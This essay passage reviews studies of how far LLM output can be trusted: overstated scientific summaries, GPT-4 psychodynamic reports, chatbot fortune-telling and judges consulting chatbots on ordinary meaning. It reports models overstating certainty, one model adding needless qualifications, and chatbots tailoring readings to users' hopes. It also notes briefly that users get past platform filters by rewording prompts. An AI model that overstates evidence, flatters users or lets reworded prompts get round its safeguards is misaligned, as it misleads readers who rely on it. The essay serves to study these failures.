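| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

The percentages may be too high, because when the program scored a claim 3 or more, a human annotator agreed only 62% of the time. But the ranking of the developers matches the one from the news rewriting, and in both studies Claude no longer has the lead it had in 2025.

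OpenAI's newest models may even be too cautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to withstand peer review. GPT-6 Astra toned down 38% of the claims and retracted 8%, compared with 15% and 0.2% for GPT-4o. Two doctoral students who checked its changes against the full papers found that most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. No model added unsupported qualifications when asked only to polish the text. The study tested revision rather than summarising, so GPT-6 Astra could still overstate findings in a summary.

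### Remedies and tests of them

Peters and Chin-Yee propose five remedies:

1. Set the temperature to 0, the least random setting.
2. Avoid prompts that warn against inaccuracy.
3. Use Claude, or try older models.
4. Have developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense.
5. Test models routinely for overgeneralisation.

The evidence for lowering the temperature is mixed. In the original study, the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 made changes in certainty more common in all their models, and most of the additional changes were increases in certainty. The two studies measured different things, but users can't count on this setting to make a summary more cautious.

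Instructions also worked better in the later study, in which Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate and to keep the original level of certainty. With all three instructions, the share of news rewrites that changed the level of certainty fell from 64% to 42%, with no sign of the earlier backfire. The instruction about certainty removed most of the tendency towards overconfidence, but the models still made many individual findings sound more or less certain than the original.

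The 2026 results make the advice to use Claude out of date. No published test seems to have tried the hidden instruction. It would almost certainly improve a model's score on Peters and Chin-Yee's measure, because that measure depends so heavily on tense. But it might not help readers much, since "the drug lowered blood pressure" still doesn't mention that the trial included only older men.

The most promising results come from giving a model the full sources and telling it to match its claims to the evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 had opened only 2% of the documents it cited, and GPT-5.6 Luna 19%. Luna worked mostly from short search extracts, which may leave out a study's limitations. When the researchers supplied the full documents and added the instructions, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 25% for Sonnet and from 29% to 12%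 for Luna. Either change alone had a much smaller effect.

One in four of Sonnet's conclusions is still overstated, so someone has to compare the important ones with the sources. Spitale and Germani propose that AI literature tools report how much they removed and how easily a reader could recover it. For the blood-pressure trial, a note that the summary omits the participants' age and sex would prompt a careful reader to check the paper.

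## Psychological reports and personal predictions

If a chatbot tells a user that she cancelled two dinners because she is afraid of intimacy, she has no document to check, unlike a doctor who doubts the summary of a paper. She can compare the claim with her own memories and feelings, but people don't always know why they act as they do, and psychodynamic therapy assumes that they often don't.

A clinician may be able to tell whether such an interpretation is reasonable, but research on how people judge descriptions of themselves suggests that the user's own judgment is much less reliable.

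### Reports on ten clients

A psychodynamic formulation is an account of why someone keeps having the same kind of difficulty. It draws on early relationships, inner conflicts (such as between desire and duty) and unconscious ways of coping. Therapists use it to guide treatment. For example, a therapist might suggest that a man who leaves every job after a row with his manager is repeating old arguments with his father. The connection with his father is an interpretation of the rows, which are facts about his life.

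Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 generated psychological reports in psychodynamic perspective*, had GPT-4 write formulations for ten people in Seoul who were distressed by recurring problems with others. They excluded anyone with severe symptoms such as delusions or suicidal impulses. The procedure had four steps:

1. Each client described the problem in more than 150 words.
2. GPT-4 wrote 14 questions based on that description, and the researchers added six about the client's parents.
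3. The client answered all 20 questions in more than 150 words each, which took at least four hours.
4. GPT-4 turned the answers into a report with five parts: the formulation, the client's psychopathology, the parents' influence, defence mechanisms and strengths. (A defence mechanism is a mostly unconscious way of protecting oneself from distress, such as denial.)

The prompt for the formulation ended with an instruction to write "more insightfully and at greater length". This is risky because the client's answers stay the same, so any new material has to come from answers GPT-4 had not yet used or from further guesswork. Kim and colleagues noticed that the finished reports seemed to draw on only some of the answers.

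Seven professors of psychiatry, each from a different hospital, read the clients' answers and the reports without knowing that an AI had written the reports. They rated each part of a report against what they would have inferred themselves. The median rating for all five parts was "similar to the level I had inferred", although "slightly lower" was equally common for the parents' influence. Between 13% and 20% of ratings were "slightly better", and none was "much better". The psychiatrists also generally agreed that the formulations were coherent and described the client as a unique individual.

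The clients were satisfied too, and most agreed that their reports were understandable, insightful, credible and useful. Even so, five of the ten would have preferred a report from a human, one preferred AI and four had no preference.

### One error or fifty

After rating the reports' quality, the psychiatrists learned that GPT-4 had written them. They then estimated the number of hallucinations per report, giving a median of 0.3, a mean of 1.3 and a range from 0.1 to 5. Four of the seven thought the errors were unlikely to cause harm, and the other three thought they could cause minor harm.

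The range is more informative than the median. All seven psychiatrists read the same ten reports, so an estimate of 0.1 errors per report means one error in the whole set, and an estimate of 5 means fifty. The highest estimate accounts for more than half of the sum used to calculate the mean.

The psychiatrists probably disagreed about what counts as an error. Kim and colleagues defined hallucinations as "distinct errors or clearly false statements". If a report says a client has two brothers and she has one, that is clearly false. If it describes her calm manner as a defence against anger at her mother, a psychiatrist may find the claim far-fetched but would struggle to call it clearly false. Some may have counted such claims anyway, but a psychiatrist who followed the definition strictly would have left out unsupported interpretations, which are the main risk in this kind of report.

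The psychiatrists could not have caught many of these errors in any case, because they never met the clients. They could not ask a follow-up question or notice that someone's voice changed when she mentioned her father. Kim and colleagues concede that experts who had interviewed the clients might have produced much better formulations than GPT-4 did.

The study also included no human-written reports. Each psychiatrist compared GPT-4's text with a formulation in their head, and reading a fluent report may well influence what a person thinks they would have inferred. A rating of "similar" could therefore mean that GPT-4 had reached the expert's conclusion independently, or that its report had influenced that conclusion. Kim and colleagues recommend that future studies have experts rate human and AI formulations blind.

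### The controlling mother

Kim and colleagues themselves identified one of the most worrying passages. A client had grown up with a strict and controlling mother. GPT-4 suggested that overcoming the pain of this relationship could have made the client more patient and better at regulating her emotions, and it presented this as a positive influence of the mother. The researchers thought the idea worth considering, but warned that a client with traumatic memories of her mother could react with severe discomfort and anger if she encountered it unprepared.

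The passage's logic is also weak, because even if the client did become patient by coping with her mother, the credit might belong to the client rather than her mother. The request may have encouraged this mistake, since this part of the report was meant to explain both the positive and the negative effects of the parents. A model that has to describe positive effects will produce some, much as GPT-4 produced forced analogies when it tried to match every feature of a concept with a counterpart.

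Kim and colleagues respond to worries about accuracy by arguing that counselling explores a person's experience and does not simply look for correct answers. People can have mixed feelings about an event, positive and negative interpretations of it can both be valid, and insisting on one precise reading could harm the client. On this view, a model's ability to suggest different perspectives is an advantage. They add that this may be why the psychiatrists rated the potential harm so low.

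This is a fair description of how an interpretation can help in therapy, where the therapist offers it as a possibility and sees how the client responds. But that doesn't make every interpretation valid, and some fail even by the standards of the theory they come from. Buattini, Barjami and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strengths, Limitations, and Future Directions of ChatGPT in Psychological Analysis*, gave ChatGPT-4 the manual for LIBET, a method of case formulation, and interviews with ten people who reported no history of mental disorder. In LIBET, a person with an "unworthy" life theme feels inferior and ashamed. ChatGPT inferred this theme from behaviour such as asking a sibling for help with a bill, but it cited only emotions like frustration and nervousness. It used the right terms and suitably cautious wording, but a reader who knew the manual could see that the evidence for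 shame was missing, without knowing anything about the participant's unconscious.

Clinicians can also agree more than the reply suggests. Antichi and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians, ChatGPT and Gemini label the defence mechanisms in the first two sessions of an American woman's psychoanalysis. The clinicians' ratings agreed well, but the two models agreed poorly with each other and with the clinicians. The models also found more defences, including more immature ones such as denial. The clinicians' agreement suggests that some labels fit the sessions better than others.

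Similar training could also explain the clinicians' agreement, and the study covered only one patient. The clinicians later accepted some of the defences that only the models had found, but a patient reading about them without a clinician's help would not have known which of these to ignore.

### Blind comparisons with clinicians

Two studies from 2026 included the human-written formulations that Kim's pilot lacked. For the first, *A comparison of the quality of integrated case formulations*, Abbas, Fosker and colleagues (2026) wrote three fictional psychiatric cases. Twenty British trainees and other junior doctors each wrote a formulation of one case, and ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model, wrote three formulations of each case. A consultant psychiatrist scored them all without knowing who had written which.

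The doctors' formulations scored 8.3 points higher than ChatGPT's on a 36-point scale. About three quarters of that gap, 6.3 points, came from covering more relevant content. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they connected the content. ChatGPT's formulations gave the right diagnosis every time and added no false facts. Two of the doctors' formulations contained inaccurate additions, including a medication that was not in the patient's history. ChatGPT took less than ten seconds and the doctors took 52 minutes on average.

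This is a good result for the model on false details, but it is little evidence about false interpretations. In the published example, ChatGPT traces a man's low self-esteem to his critical and distant father. The man is fictional, so his low self-esteem has no actual cause to check the explanation against, and the assessor could judge only whether it was plausible and relevant.

In the second study, Yokotani, Jikihara and Koiwa (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs Based on Meta-Analysis Papers Improve the Quality of Case Formulation*, used 25 fictional accounts by parents under stress, based on episodes from Japanese blogs. A human expert and several versions of a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote a formulation for every parent, addressed to the parent. Some versions also received relevant findings from a database that the researchers had built from 1,544 abstracts of meta-analyses, which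 are studies that pool earlier results. A psychologist who did not know the source of each text gave these average ratings out of 7:

| | Claude alone | Claude with research findings | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 5.36 | 5.64 | 6.20 |
| Correctness | 4.56 | 5.96 | 5.12 |
| Completeness | 4.60 | 6.12 | 4.32 |
| Feasibility | 4.76 | 5.48 | 5.12 |

The research findings clearly improved Claude's ratings and put it ahead of the expert on correctness and completeness. The expert did best on consistency and always used accessible language, while the versions of Claude did so only 64% to 80% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because the expert's texts were much shorter, so the psychologist may have guessed who wrote them. Both studies also relied on a single rater.

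The expert scored low for completeness partly because they had deliberately left out material that a client might not be able to take in. In some severe cases, the expert was unsure whether to confront the client with a diagnostic impression. One account came from an exhausted mother who already blamed herself. The authorities had taken her disabled son into temporary care after she admitted to desperate thoughts. Claude, supplied with research findings, reassured her that asking for help was responsible, but it also told her that a parent's stress, anxiety and depression can affect a child's condition. That is relevant, and the research may well support it, but a therapist might still decide not to tell her that week. Leaving it out would lower the therapist's score for completeness.

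Newer models may do better than either study suggests. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) found that leading models scored higher than mental health professionals at diagnosing patients from life stories the patients had written. But the professionals had to work from text alone, when they would normally see and talk to the patient.

### What supervision would involve

Kim and colleagues conclude that psychotherapists or psychiatrists may need to supervise the use of such reports. A therapist could change an interpretation, explain it to the client, or keep the report as a first assessment of possible conflicts and defences. Some laws now restrict AI therapy, but the clinical reasons for supervision would apply even without them.

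In *Artificial intelligence and psychoanalysis*, Rabeyron (2025) doubts that a model can show tact when delivering an interpretation, because it cannot feel emotion or compassion. He also expects it to struggle with transference, in which a patient unconsciously carries patterns from earlier relationships over to the therapist. The case of the controlling mother calls for a simpler kind of tact, which requires knowing how the client feels about her mother now and whether she is ready to hear something good about her. A chatbot could ask, but GPT-4 in Kim's study wrote a finished report without access to the client's reaction.

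Supervision of this kind takes time. In *Patterns vs. Patients*, an expert needed about five hours to analyse one life story properly. A psychiatrist who reads only the AI's report can correct its tone and spot contradictions, but checking the report against 20 long answers takes much more work.

Links to the source can help people check AI interpretations. *InsightFlow* (2026) used a small model, Llama-3 8B, to turn therapy conversations into diagrams of a patient's problems and their causes. The model's diagrams differed from clinicians' diagrams about as much as clinicians' diagrams differed from one another. The model tended to reuse the patient's own words, so a therapist can quickly find the statement behind each item. The connections between items are harder to check, because a transcript can confirm that a patient mentioned poor sleep and arguments at work but may not show that one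 caused the other. The model evaluated every possible pair of items and often drew connections that clinicians had not. Experts found these connections plausible, but that does not establish that they are true.

Human reviewers also fill gaps in the evidence. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and clinicians assess psychiatric symptoms. According to the Central Institute of Mental Health's *Study provides initial evidence of AI's potential in psychopathological assessment*, the clinicians were more likely to infer from incomplete information that a symptom was present or absent. The model more often marked the symptom "unassessable", especially when the assessment depended on something visible, and this is how abstention should work. Kim's reports had five parts to fill,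 and a prompt that allowed GPT-4 to leave one blank might have made them safer.

The need for supervision is plausible but largely untested. Kim and colleagues did not compare clients who read their reports alone with clients who discussed them with a therapist. Their ten clients were mostly pleased, but the study excluded the people most likely to be hurt by a badly timed interpretation.

### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

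A client's satisfaction is weak evidence that a report is accurate, because people tend to accept vague and general descriptions as uniquely true of themselves. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect or the Forer effect. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch. Each believed it was based on a test they had taken, and most rated it as highly accurate.

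A typical Barnum statement would be "You are confident with friends, but in private you sometimes doubt your decisions." Hardly anyone could call this false, and it says almost nothing. Goren and colleagues' measure of information, which gave "born in London" a score of 0.39, makes the point precisely. If a description fits 90% of the 12,352,844 people in their database, then

information = 1 − log(0.9 × 12,352,844) / log(12,352,844) ≈ 0.006

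The reader mistakenly concludes that the writer has understood her in particular. She may then trust the next claim, which might be specific and wrong.

*Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds that people are especially ready to accept vague statements when they are positive. Chatbots can also mix general claims with details the user has just supplied. "You put other people first, as when you drove your sister to the airport" sounds more personal than "You put other people first", although the added detail came from the user.

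GPT-4's reports were probably not all of this kind, since the psychiatrists generally agreed that the formulations described unique individuals. A direct test, which Kim and colleagues did not try, would be to give each client her own report and another client's, with identifying details removed, and ask which was hers.

### Belief in fictitious predictions

The apparent source of a statement can also affect whether people believe it. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people completed fictitious assessments based on astrology and personality, then played a simulated investment game. They then read fictitious predictions about their future investing that supposedly came from AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half of the participants received positive predictions and half received negative ones. They rated the predictions from 1 to 7 for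 validity, reliability, usefulness and how personal they seemed.

The baseline rating of perceived validity was 5.10. This is a statistical model's estimate for a positive prediction attributed to AI, with the other characteristics at their reference values (such as female and educated to bachelor's level), not the average of all ratings. Predictions attributed to astrology scored 0.66 points lower, while those attributed to personality psychology scored about the same as those attributed to AI.

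Negative predictions scored 1.19 points lower than positive ones, and this gap did not differ significantly between the three sources. Subtracting it from the baseline gives 3.91, just below the middle of the scale. The participants had no better evidence for the positive predictions than for the negative ones, so the gap looks like wishful thinking. Training a model on such ratings would reward it for making positive predictions.

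Lee and colleagues expected people with a more analytic cognitive style to find AI more credible than the other sources. They measured cognitive style with a combined score from a short reasoning test and a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking. Each additional point was associated with a validity rating 0.13 points higher, but this association was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.26).

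This null result does not rule out an effect of cognitive style. The scores spanned about seven points, so the interval is compatible with both no difference between the most and least analytic participants and a difference of almost two points. But the larger difference would mean that analytic people believed the predictions more, so the experiment gives no sign that analytic thinking protected anyone.

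Other traits did predict belief. On average, the rating of validity rose by 0.02 points for each point on a scale of paranormal belief. Scores on that scale ranged from 15 to 95, so the predicted difference between the extremes is 1.6 points. People with more positive attitudes to AI also found its predictions more valid. Participants who believed the astrological predictions tended to believe the AI's too, a pattern that Lee and colleagues call "rational superstition". Part of this pattern may arise because people who use the high end of one rating scale often do the same on the next.

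The experiment measures belief in a source, not the accuracy of any model. It does support the premise that readers often miss plausible falsehoods, at least when the falsehoods are flattering and about the readers' own future.

### Asking a chatbot for one's fortune

People also seek out such predictions. After the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in early 2025, many users in China began asking it to tell their fortunes. They mostly want to know about exams, jobs and former partners, whereas Sato's tarot prompt was a request for a new science. Users typically tell the model to act as a master of Bazi, a traditional system for predicting a person's fate from the year, month, day and hour of birth.

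*Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify more than 23,000 posts and comments about the practice from the social network Xiaohongshu. Of these, 42.8% expressed belief in the readings and 17.8% disbelief, while the rest were neutral or unclear. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,045 posts by hand and found that 28% expressed trust, 36% scepticism and 6% outright distrust. (This Lin is not the author of *Six misconceptions about large language models*.) The second study had a separate category for posts expressing doubts, such as whether the model was just being nice, which may explain much of the difference between the results.

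Neither study measured how often the predictions came true. Li and colleagues point out that people are more likely to post about an amazing success than a dull failure, and that sceptics rarely join these discussions. Readers also help make the predictions seem accurate. One interviewee called DeepSeek's tarot readings "incredibly accurate" because they seemed to foretell whether her boyfriend would get a traffic ticket. In one reading, the police might have spotted him but were too lazy to write the ticket. If no ticket comes, nobody can tell whether the police were too lazy to write it or never noticed him.

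Even people who believe in Bazi can easily identify some errors. A reading starts with a chart, which the diviner works out from the time of birth by fixed rules, and several users complained that DeepSeek got theirs wrong. A user who knows the rules can correct the chart but has no comparable way to check the interpretation that follows, which is stated just as confidently.

Some users test the answers themselves by asking the same question in a new chat, and they lose faith when the answer changes. This is much like the two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested. Others compare DeepSeek with Gemini or ChatGPT and treat agreement as confirmation. An unstable answer is a good reason for doubt, but agreement between models proves little here, because models that have learned the same tradition from similar texts may well give the same baseless reading.

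Ling and colleagues interviewed 22 users and found that some rephrased a question until they liked the answer. One business owner said he has the AI tell his fortune "again and again until I'm happy with it". Enough repeats will almost certainly produce a favourable reading. If each reading independently has an even chance of being favourable, the chance of at least one in four attempts is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

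The effects on what people do seem modest. Lin and colleagues interviewed 20 users and watched them consult a chatbot. Seventeen noticed that it adapted its answers to their tone and hopes, and two of them said they expected or readily accepted this. Seventeen participants also rated their confidence about a future event from 0 to 100% before and after a reading. The average change was 9.5 points, and five people's ratings did not change. One woman who was miserable at work found comfort in the chatbot's suggestion that she treat the office as an "observation game".

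The readings affected when participants acted more than what they decided to do. One participant put off resigning after the chatbot advised against leaving in 2025, another postponed entering a competition and a third suspended investments. These are the participants' own accounts, and at least the first already had doubts about leaving. Still, delaying a job change by a year is a serious consequence of a prediction that had no basis.

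Ling and colleagues found that the AI tools could not decline potentially harmful requests that traditional fortune-tellers would refuse on ethical grounds. Chinese platforms sometimes filter occult content to comply with government rules, but Li and colleagues report that many users still get readings by wording their prompts carefully.

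## Judges asking chatbots what words mean

Since 2024, a few American judges have asked chatbots for help interpreting words. Rereading an insurance policy gives a judge only a limited check on a chatbot's interpretation of it, because disputes about wording usually reach a court only after two sides have read the same words and disagreed.

### Ordinary meaning

US judges often give the words of a contract or statute their ordinary meaning, roughly what those words would convey to an ordinary speaker of American English. The idea is central to textualism, the theory the Supreme Court now applies in nearly all cases about statutes. According to *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), most textualists regard ordinary meaning as at least partly a matter of fact. During argument in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), Chief Justice John Roberts suggested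 that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful method.

Courts have traditionally relied on dictionaries and on rules of thumb called canons. One canon limits general words at the end of a list to things like those already listed, so "cars, vans and other vehicles" probably leaves out aeroplanes. Some judges now also search large collections of real text, a method called corpus linguistics, or cite surveys. These tools leave room for choice, and critics have long complained of "dictionary shopping", in which a judge looks through dictionaries until one supports the preferred result.

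Unlike most interpretations, a claim about a word's ordinary meaning can be roughly checked with a survey. Researchers can ask a thousand people whether a sprinkler system counts as landscaping and compare a chatbot's answer with theirs, but no poll could establish why a particular woman cancelled two dinners. A court may still have legal reasons to depart from the survey result.

### The trampoline and the gun

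James Snell planted trees and shrubs for a family and installed a sprinkler system. He also put in a ground-level trampoline, for which he dug a pit and built a wall with a wooden cap. A girl later hit her face on the wood, according to the claim against him. Snell's insurance covered "landscaping", and his insurer argued that installing a trampoline was not landscaping.

*Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* reached the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit in 2024. Judge Kevin Newsom had spent many hours on the word "landscaping" when he had a clerk ask ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT defined it as changing the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, with examples such as trees, paths and fences. Newsom then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT answered that it could be, because it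 changes the appearance and function of the space. Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave a similar definition but a more equivocal answer about the trampoline.

These answers did not decide the case. On his application for the policy, Snell had ticked "no" when asked whether he did any construction of recreational or playground equipment. Under Alabama law the application is part of the contract, so the majority did not need to rule on "landscaping". Newsom described his experiment in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. He wrote that he had first thought the idea ludicrous and was now "a pretty firm 'maybe'".

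Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, the same court considered the case of a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left within about a minute. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Newsom asked ChatGPT for the phrase's ordinary meaning and then asked Claude twice. Claude's two answers differed slightly, which shook him, so he put the question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each. The wording varied, but he found that the thirty answers shared the idea that restraint required tangible force, through bodily contact or an object.

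By the chatbots' definition, pointing a gun at someone would not seem to be enough for the longer sentence. The court applied it anyway, because its own earlier decisions had allowed it for robberies without physical contact.

### The case for one more tool

Newsom mainly argues that models learn from an enormous range of ordinary writing, from dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, and can therefore predict how people ordinarily use a phrase. They can also use context to distinguish a bat in an attic from a baseball bat. They cost little, and a judge can publish the exact questions and answers, whereas judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another.

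He sees models as an addition to dictionaries and canons, not a replacement for them. In *Snell* he wrote that they are best used to show how people use language, as a dictionary does, and not to apply a meaning to particular facts. But his own question about the trampoline asked for a meaning to be applied to particular facts, and it produced the answer that would have mattered most to Snell.

Two law professors, Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, make a fuller case in *Generative Interpretation* (2024), which Newsom cites. They argue that models can help courts estimate what a contract's words mean in context, measure how ambiguous a clause is and fill gaps. They present this as a workable method for parties who cannot afford expensive litigation. They reject the idea of robot judges and say the techniques still need validation, but they also call the method "good enough for many cases".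 Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, point out this mixture of caution and confidence.

Newsom accepts that models hallucinate, but he thinks this matters most for specific questions with specific answers and less for the general meaning of a phrase. The opposite could equally be true, since a slightly overbroad definition is harder to catch than an invented court case.

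### Nine versions of one question

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of these claims. It uses 138 short insurance disputes from an earlier study, in which about 1,300 Americans judged whether the policy covered the loss. An average of 30 people judged each dispute. In one dispute, a policy covers a car's "accessories" and an accident damages the driver's satnav.

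The researchers asked 15 models about each dispute in nine ways. Two versions asked whether the insurance covered the person, "yes or no" or "no or yes", and a third asked whether the insurance did not cover the person. Four asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the person was or was not covered. The last two offered the answers as options A and B, in either order. All nine versions asked for the same judgment, so a reliable model should give the same one every time.

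This happened in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Tossing a coin for every question would give about 8, since the chance of nine matching tosses is 2 × (1/2)⁹. But the models differed greatly, which this total doesn't show. The next table shows how many of the nine versions gave the majority answer for each of the 138 disputes, alongside the results expected from coin tosses.

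| Versions in agreement | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 70B | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 25 | 68 |
| 6 of 9 | 9 | 33 | 45 |
| 7 of 9 | 57 | 78 | 19 |
| 8 of 9 | 63 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 of 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-4 was much more consistent than chance, with at least seven versions agreeing for 91% of the disputes. But three small models each gave the same judgment on all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question, so their answers were uninformative.

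Some versions were also harder than any question a judge would be likely to ask. "Do you disagree with the statement that John is not covered?" would confuse many people. Four versions, three of them with "disagree" or "not" in the question, produced 67% of the minority answers, while the plain yes-or-no question was in the minority only 9% of the time. Still, when the researchers left out the four worst versions, the other five agreed in only 33% of cases, so a lawyer who wanted a particular answer could often find a wording that produced it.

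The comparison with people avoids this objection because it can use each model's best version. GPT-4 did best on the plain question. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policy covered the loss (R² = 0.60). They also predicted the majority's view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". The 83% is slightly inflated because the researchers used the human answers to set the cutoff between "covered" and "not covered".

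In one of GPT-4's worst misses, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint and the tub cracks. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from "an internal source, such as a burst pipe". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did. A judge who saw only GPT-4's answer would not have known that most people disagreed.

Most of the 15 models were small or had little training beyond next-word prediction. Purushothama and colleagues chose them partly to test the claim that training on a vast amount of text is enough, and their results are strong evidence against it. The results are weaker evidence about current chatbots. In a follow-up that the paper summarises, Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 with reasoning switched on gave relatively stable answers when questions were reworded, but those answers still did not match people's well. Newer models may therefore become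 more consistent and still be unreliable guides to what ordinary people think.

### The first filing or the second

Grimmelmann and colleagues distinguish two problems. A method has a reliability gap if irrelevant changes alter its results, and an epistemic gap if nobody has shown that it measures what it is meant to measure. They demonstrate the reliability gap by reworking cases that supporters had used as examples.

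In *Famiglio v. Famiglio*, a prenuptial agreement measured the length of a marriage up to the filing of a divorce petition. The wife filed one, withdrew it and filed another several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which one counted. Arbel and Hoffman gave the clause to an OpenAI model called davinci-003. They looked at the probabilities for the word that would complete "The ___ filing", rather than at the model's finished answer. "Second" had a probability of 94.72% and "first" had 0.68%.

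OpenAI has since withdrawn that model. In the replacement it recommended, "first" was more than twice as likely as "second". The result also depended on the words just before the gap. GPT-3.5 favoured "first" by two to one in "the ___ filing", but favoured "second" by five to one in "the date of the ___ filing". Because a model predicts each word from the words before it, a trivial change in wording earlier in the sentence could determine who got the money. The 94.72% was the probability of a word in one sentence, not the probability that an English speaker would read the agreement that way.

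Making the question multiple choice made things worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet both gave option A a probability above 90%, whether A was the first filing or the second. A judge who compared the two models would have been reassured by their agreement, which came only from the order of the options. GPT-4 Turbo seemed less sensitive to order, but its answers changed with the names. It immediately chose the second filing 18% of the time when Jennie filed and Mark had to pay, and 49% when the researchers swapped the names.

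They also repeated Newsom's two questions about landscaping 1,000 times with a version of GPT-3.5, then did the same with a more casual wording:

| First question | Trampoline: yes | No | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
| "whats landscaping mean?" | 6.6% | 42.4% | 51.0% |

The casual wording is arguably closer to how ordinary people write, and it turned a slight lean towards Snell into a strong lean towards his insurer.

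Technical settings can matter just as much. Arbel and Hoffman studied whether "flood" in an insurance policy includes man-made floods by measuring the distance between numerical representations of the clause and of various natural and man-made causes. Grimmelmann and colleagues varied where the code measured from and how it rescaled the scores. Of the four combinations, one contradicted the appeals court's decision, one supported it, one was inconclusive and one failed the method's own quality check. A judge would have little basis for choosing among them.

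### Reading everything about English

Better models and repeated questions could improve reliability, but a consistent method can still measure the wrong thing. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare this to surveying people who eat breakfast cereal about the temperature of the sun. A huge sample would measure their opinions precisely, but not the sun's temperature.

Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that exposure to text proves nothing by itself, since one could read the same text aloud to a tortoise. They are answering the usual reply that models are trained on nearly everything on the internet, so they must have learned how people use words. They accept that a model, unlike a tortoise, can write fluent English afterwards, but say the evidence has to come from what a model can do. Fluency also doesn't show that a model can report accurately on usage.

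Waldon and colleagues explain why a model might have one of these two abilities without the other. Its training text contains examples of people using words, but also a great deal of commentary on words, some of it wrong. They found a forum post claiming that "any" should always take a singular noun, but "any blueberries" is correct English. A chatbot that answers a question about meaning may be imitating such commentary rather than summarising the examples. In an experiment they cite, models usually gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, but their answers to direct questions about whether a sentence was good English did not always match those probabilities. A model could likewise give "landscaping" a low probability as a word for trampoline work and still say yes when a judge asks whether the work is landscaping.

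Chatbots' answers therefore need an external check, and early results were poor. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tried four ways of asking GPT-3.5 Turbo about terms in statutes and compared its answers with a survey of 2,800 English speakers. With three of the four, the results differed significantly from the survey's.

Newsom checked whether the answers matched his own impression of English, and they did. But it is unclear what he would have done if they hadn't. If he would have dismissed them, the chatbots could only have made him more confident in what he already thought.

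### Why a persuasive opinion is not enough

Some supporters want models to decide whole cases. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, gave Claude the briefs from 37 Supreme Court cases, and it reached the same result as the Court in 27. He often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. Grimmelmann and colleagues object that he cannot measure Claude's accuracy against the Court and also side with Claude when the two differ. He would need some other standard of good judging, and evidence that Claude meets it.

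Their legal argument starts from the inference readers make when a written opinion contains careful reasoning from the law to a result, which is that a judge went through that reasoning. That inference was sensible when such text was hard to produce any other way. A language model can write an equally polished opinion for either side on request, so the polish no longer shows that anyone has weighed the arguments, the same problem teachers have with take-home essays.

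They also argue that a correct result would not be enough. A valid proof is still valid if a mathematician receives it in a dream. But if a judge let her pet octopus choose the winner and then wrote a flawless opinion, people would rightly reject the decision. A court's authority depends on a good-faith, rational process, and the opinion is only evidence of that process.

This is a strong argument against handing over a decision or trusting a reading because it sounds convincing. It is weaker against Newsom, who consulted dictionaries, did his own reasoning and published what he had asked. A judge can get an idea from anywhere, provided she then tests it properly. But a judge who lets a chatbot's definition settle a close question has to rely on its accuracy, so the epistemic gap is again a problem.

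### "Physically restrained", argued both ways

Waldon and colleagues wanted to know whether a careful judge could get a biased answer without asking an obviously biased question. They used Ministral 8B, a small open model, with a low temperature and a fixed random seed so that others could reproduce the output exactly. Newsom's original questions produced answers much like the ones he had received. The output described the trampoline as a landscaping project and defined physical restraint in terms of physical force or means.

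They then changed the questions slightly. When they added "If not, what would you call it?" to the trampoline question, Ministral now answered that installing a trampoline is not typically landscaping. For the robbery case, they asked what kinds of meanings people associate with "physically restrained" in ordinary English. The answer listed six, the last being a broader sense of feeling held back emotionally or psychologically.

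The trampoline answer clearly reversed. Waldon and colleagues say the second pair of answers also contradict each other, but this is less convincing because the new answer still began with physical means, and a question asking for several kinds of meaning invites a figurative one. The demonstration used one small model and one random seed, and the researchers present it only as proof that the problem can occur.

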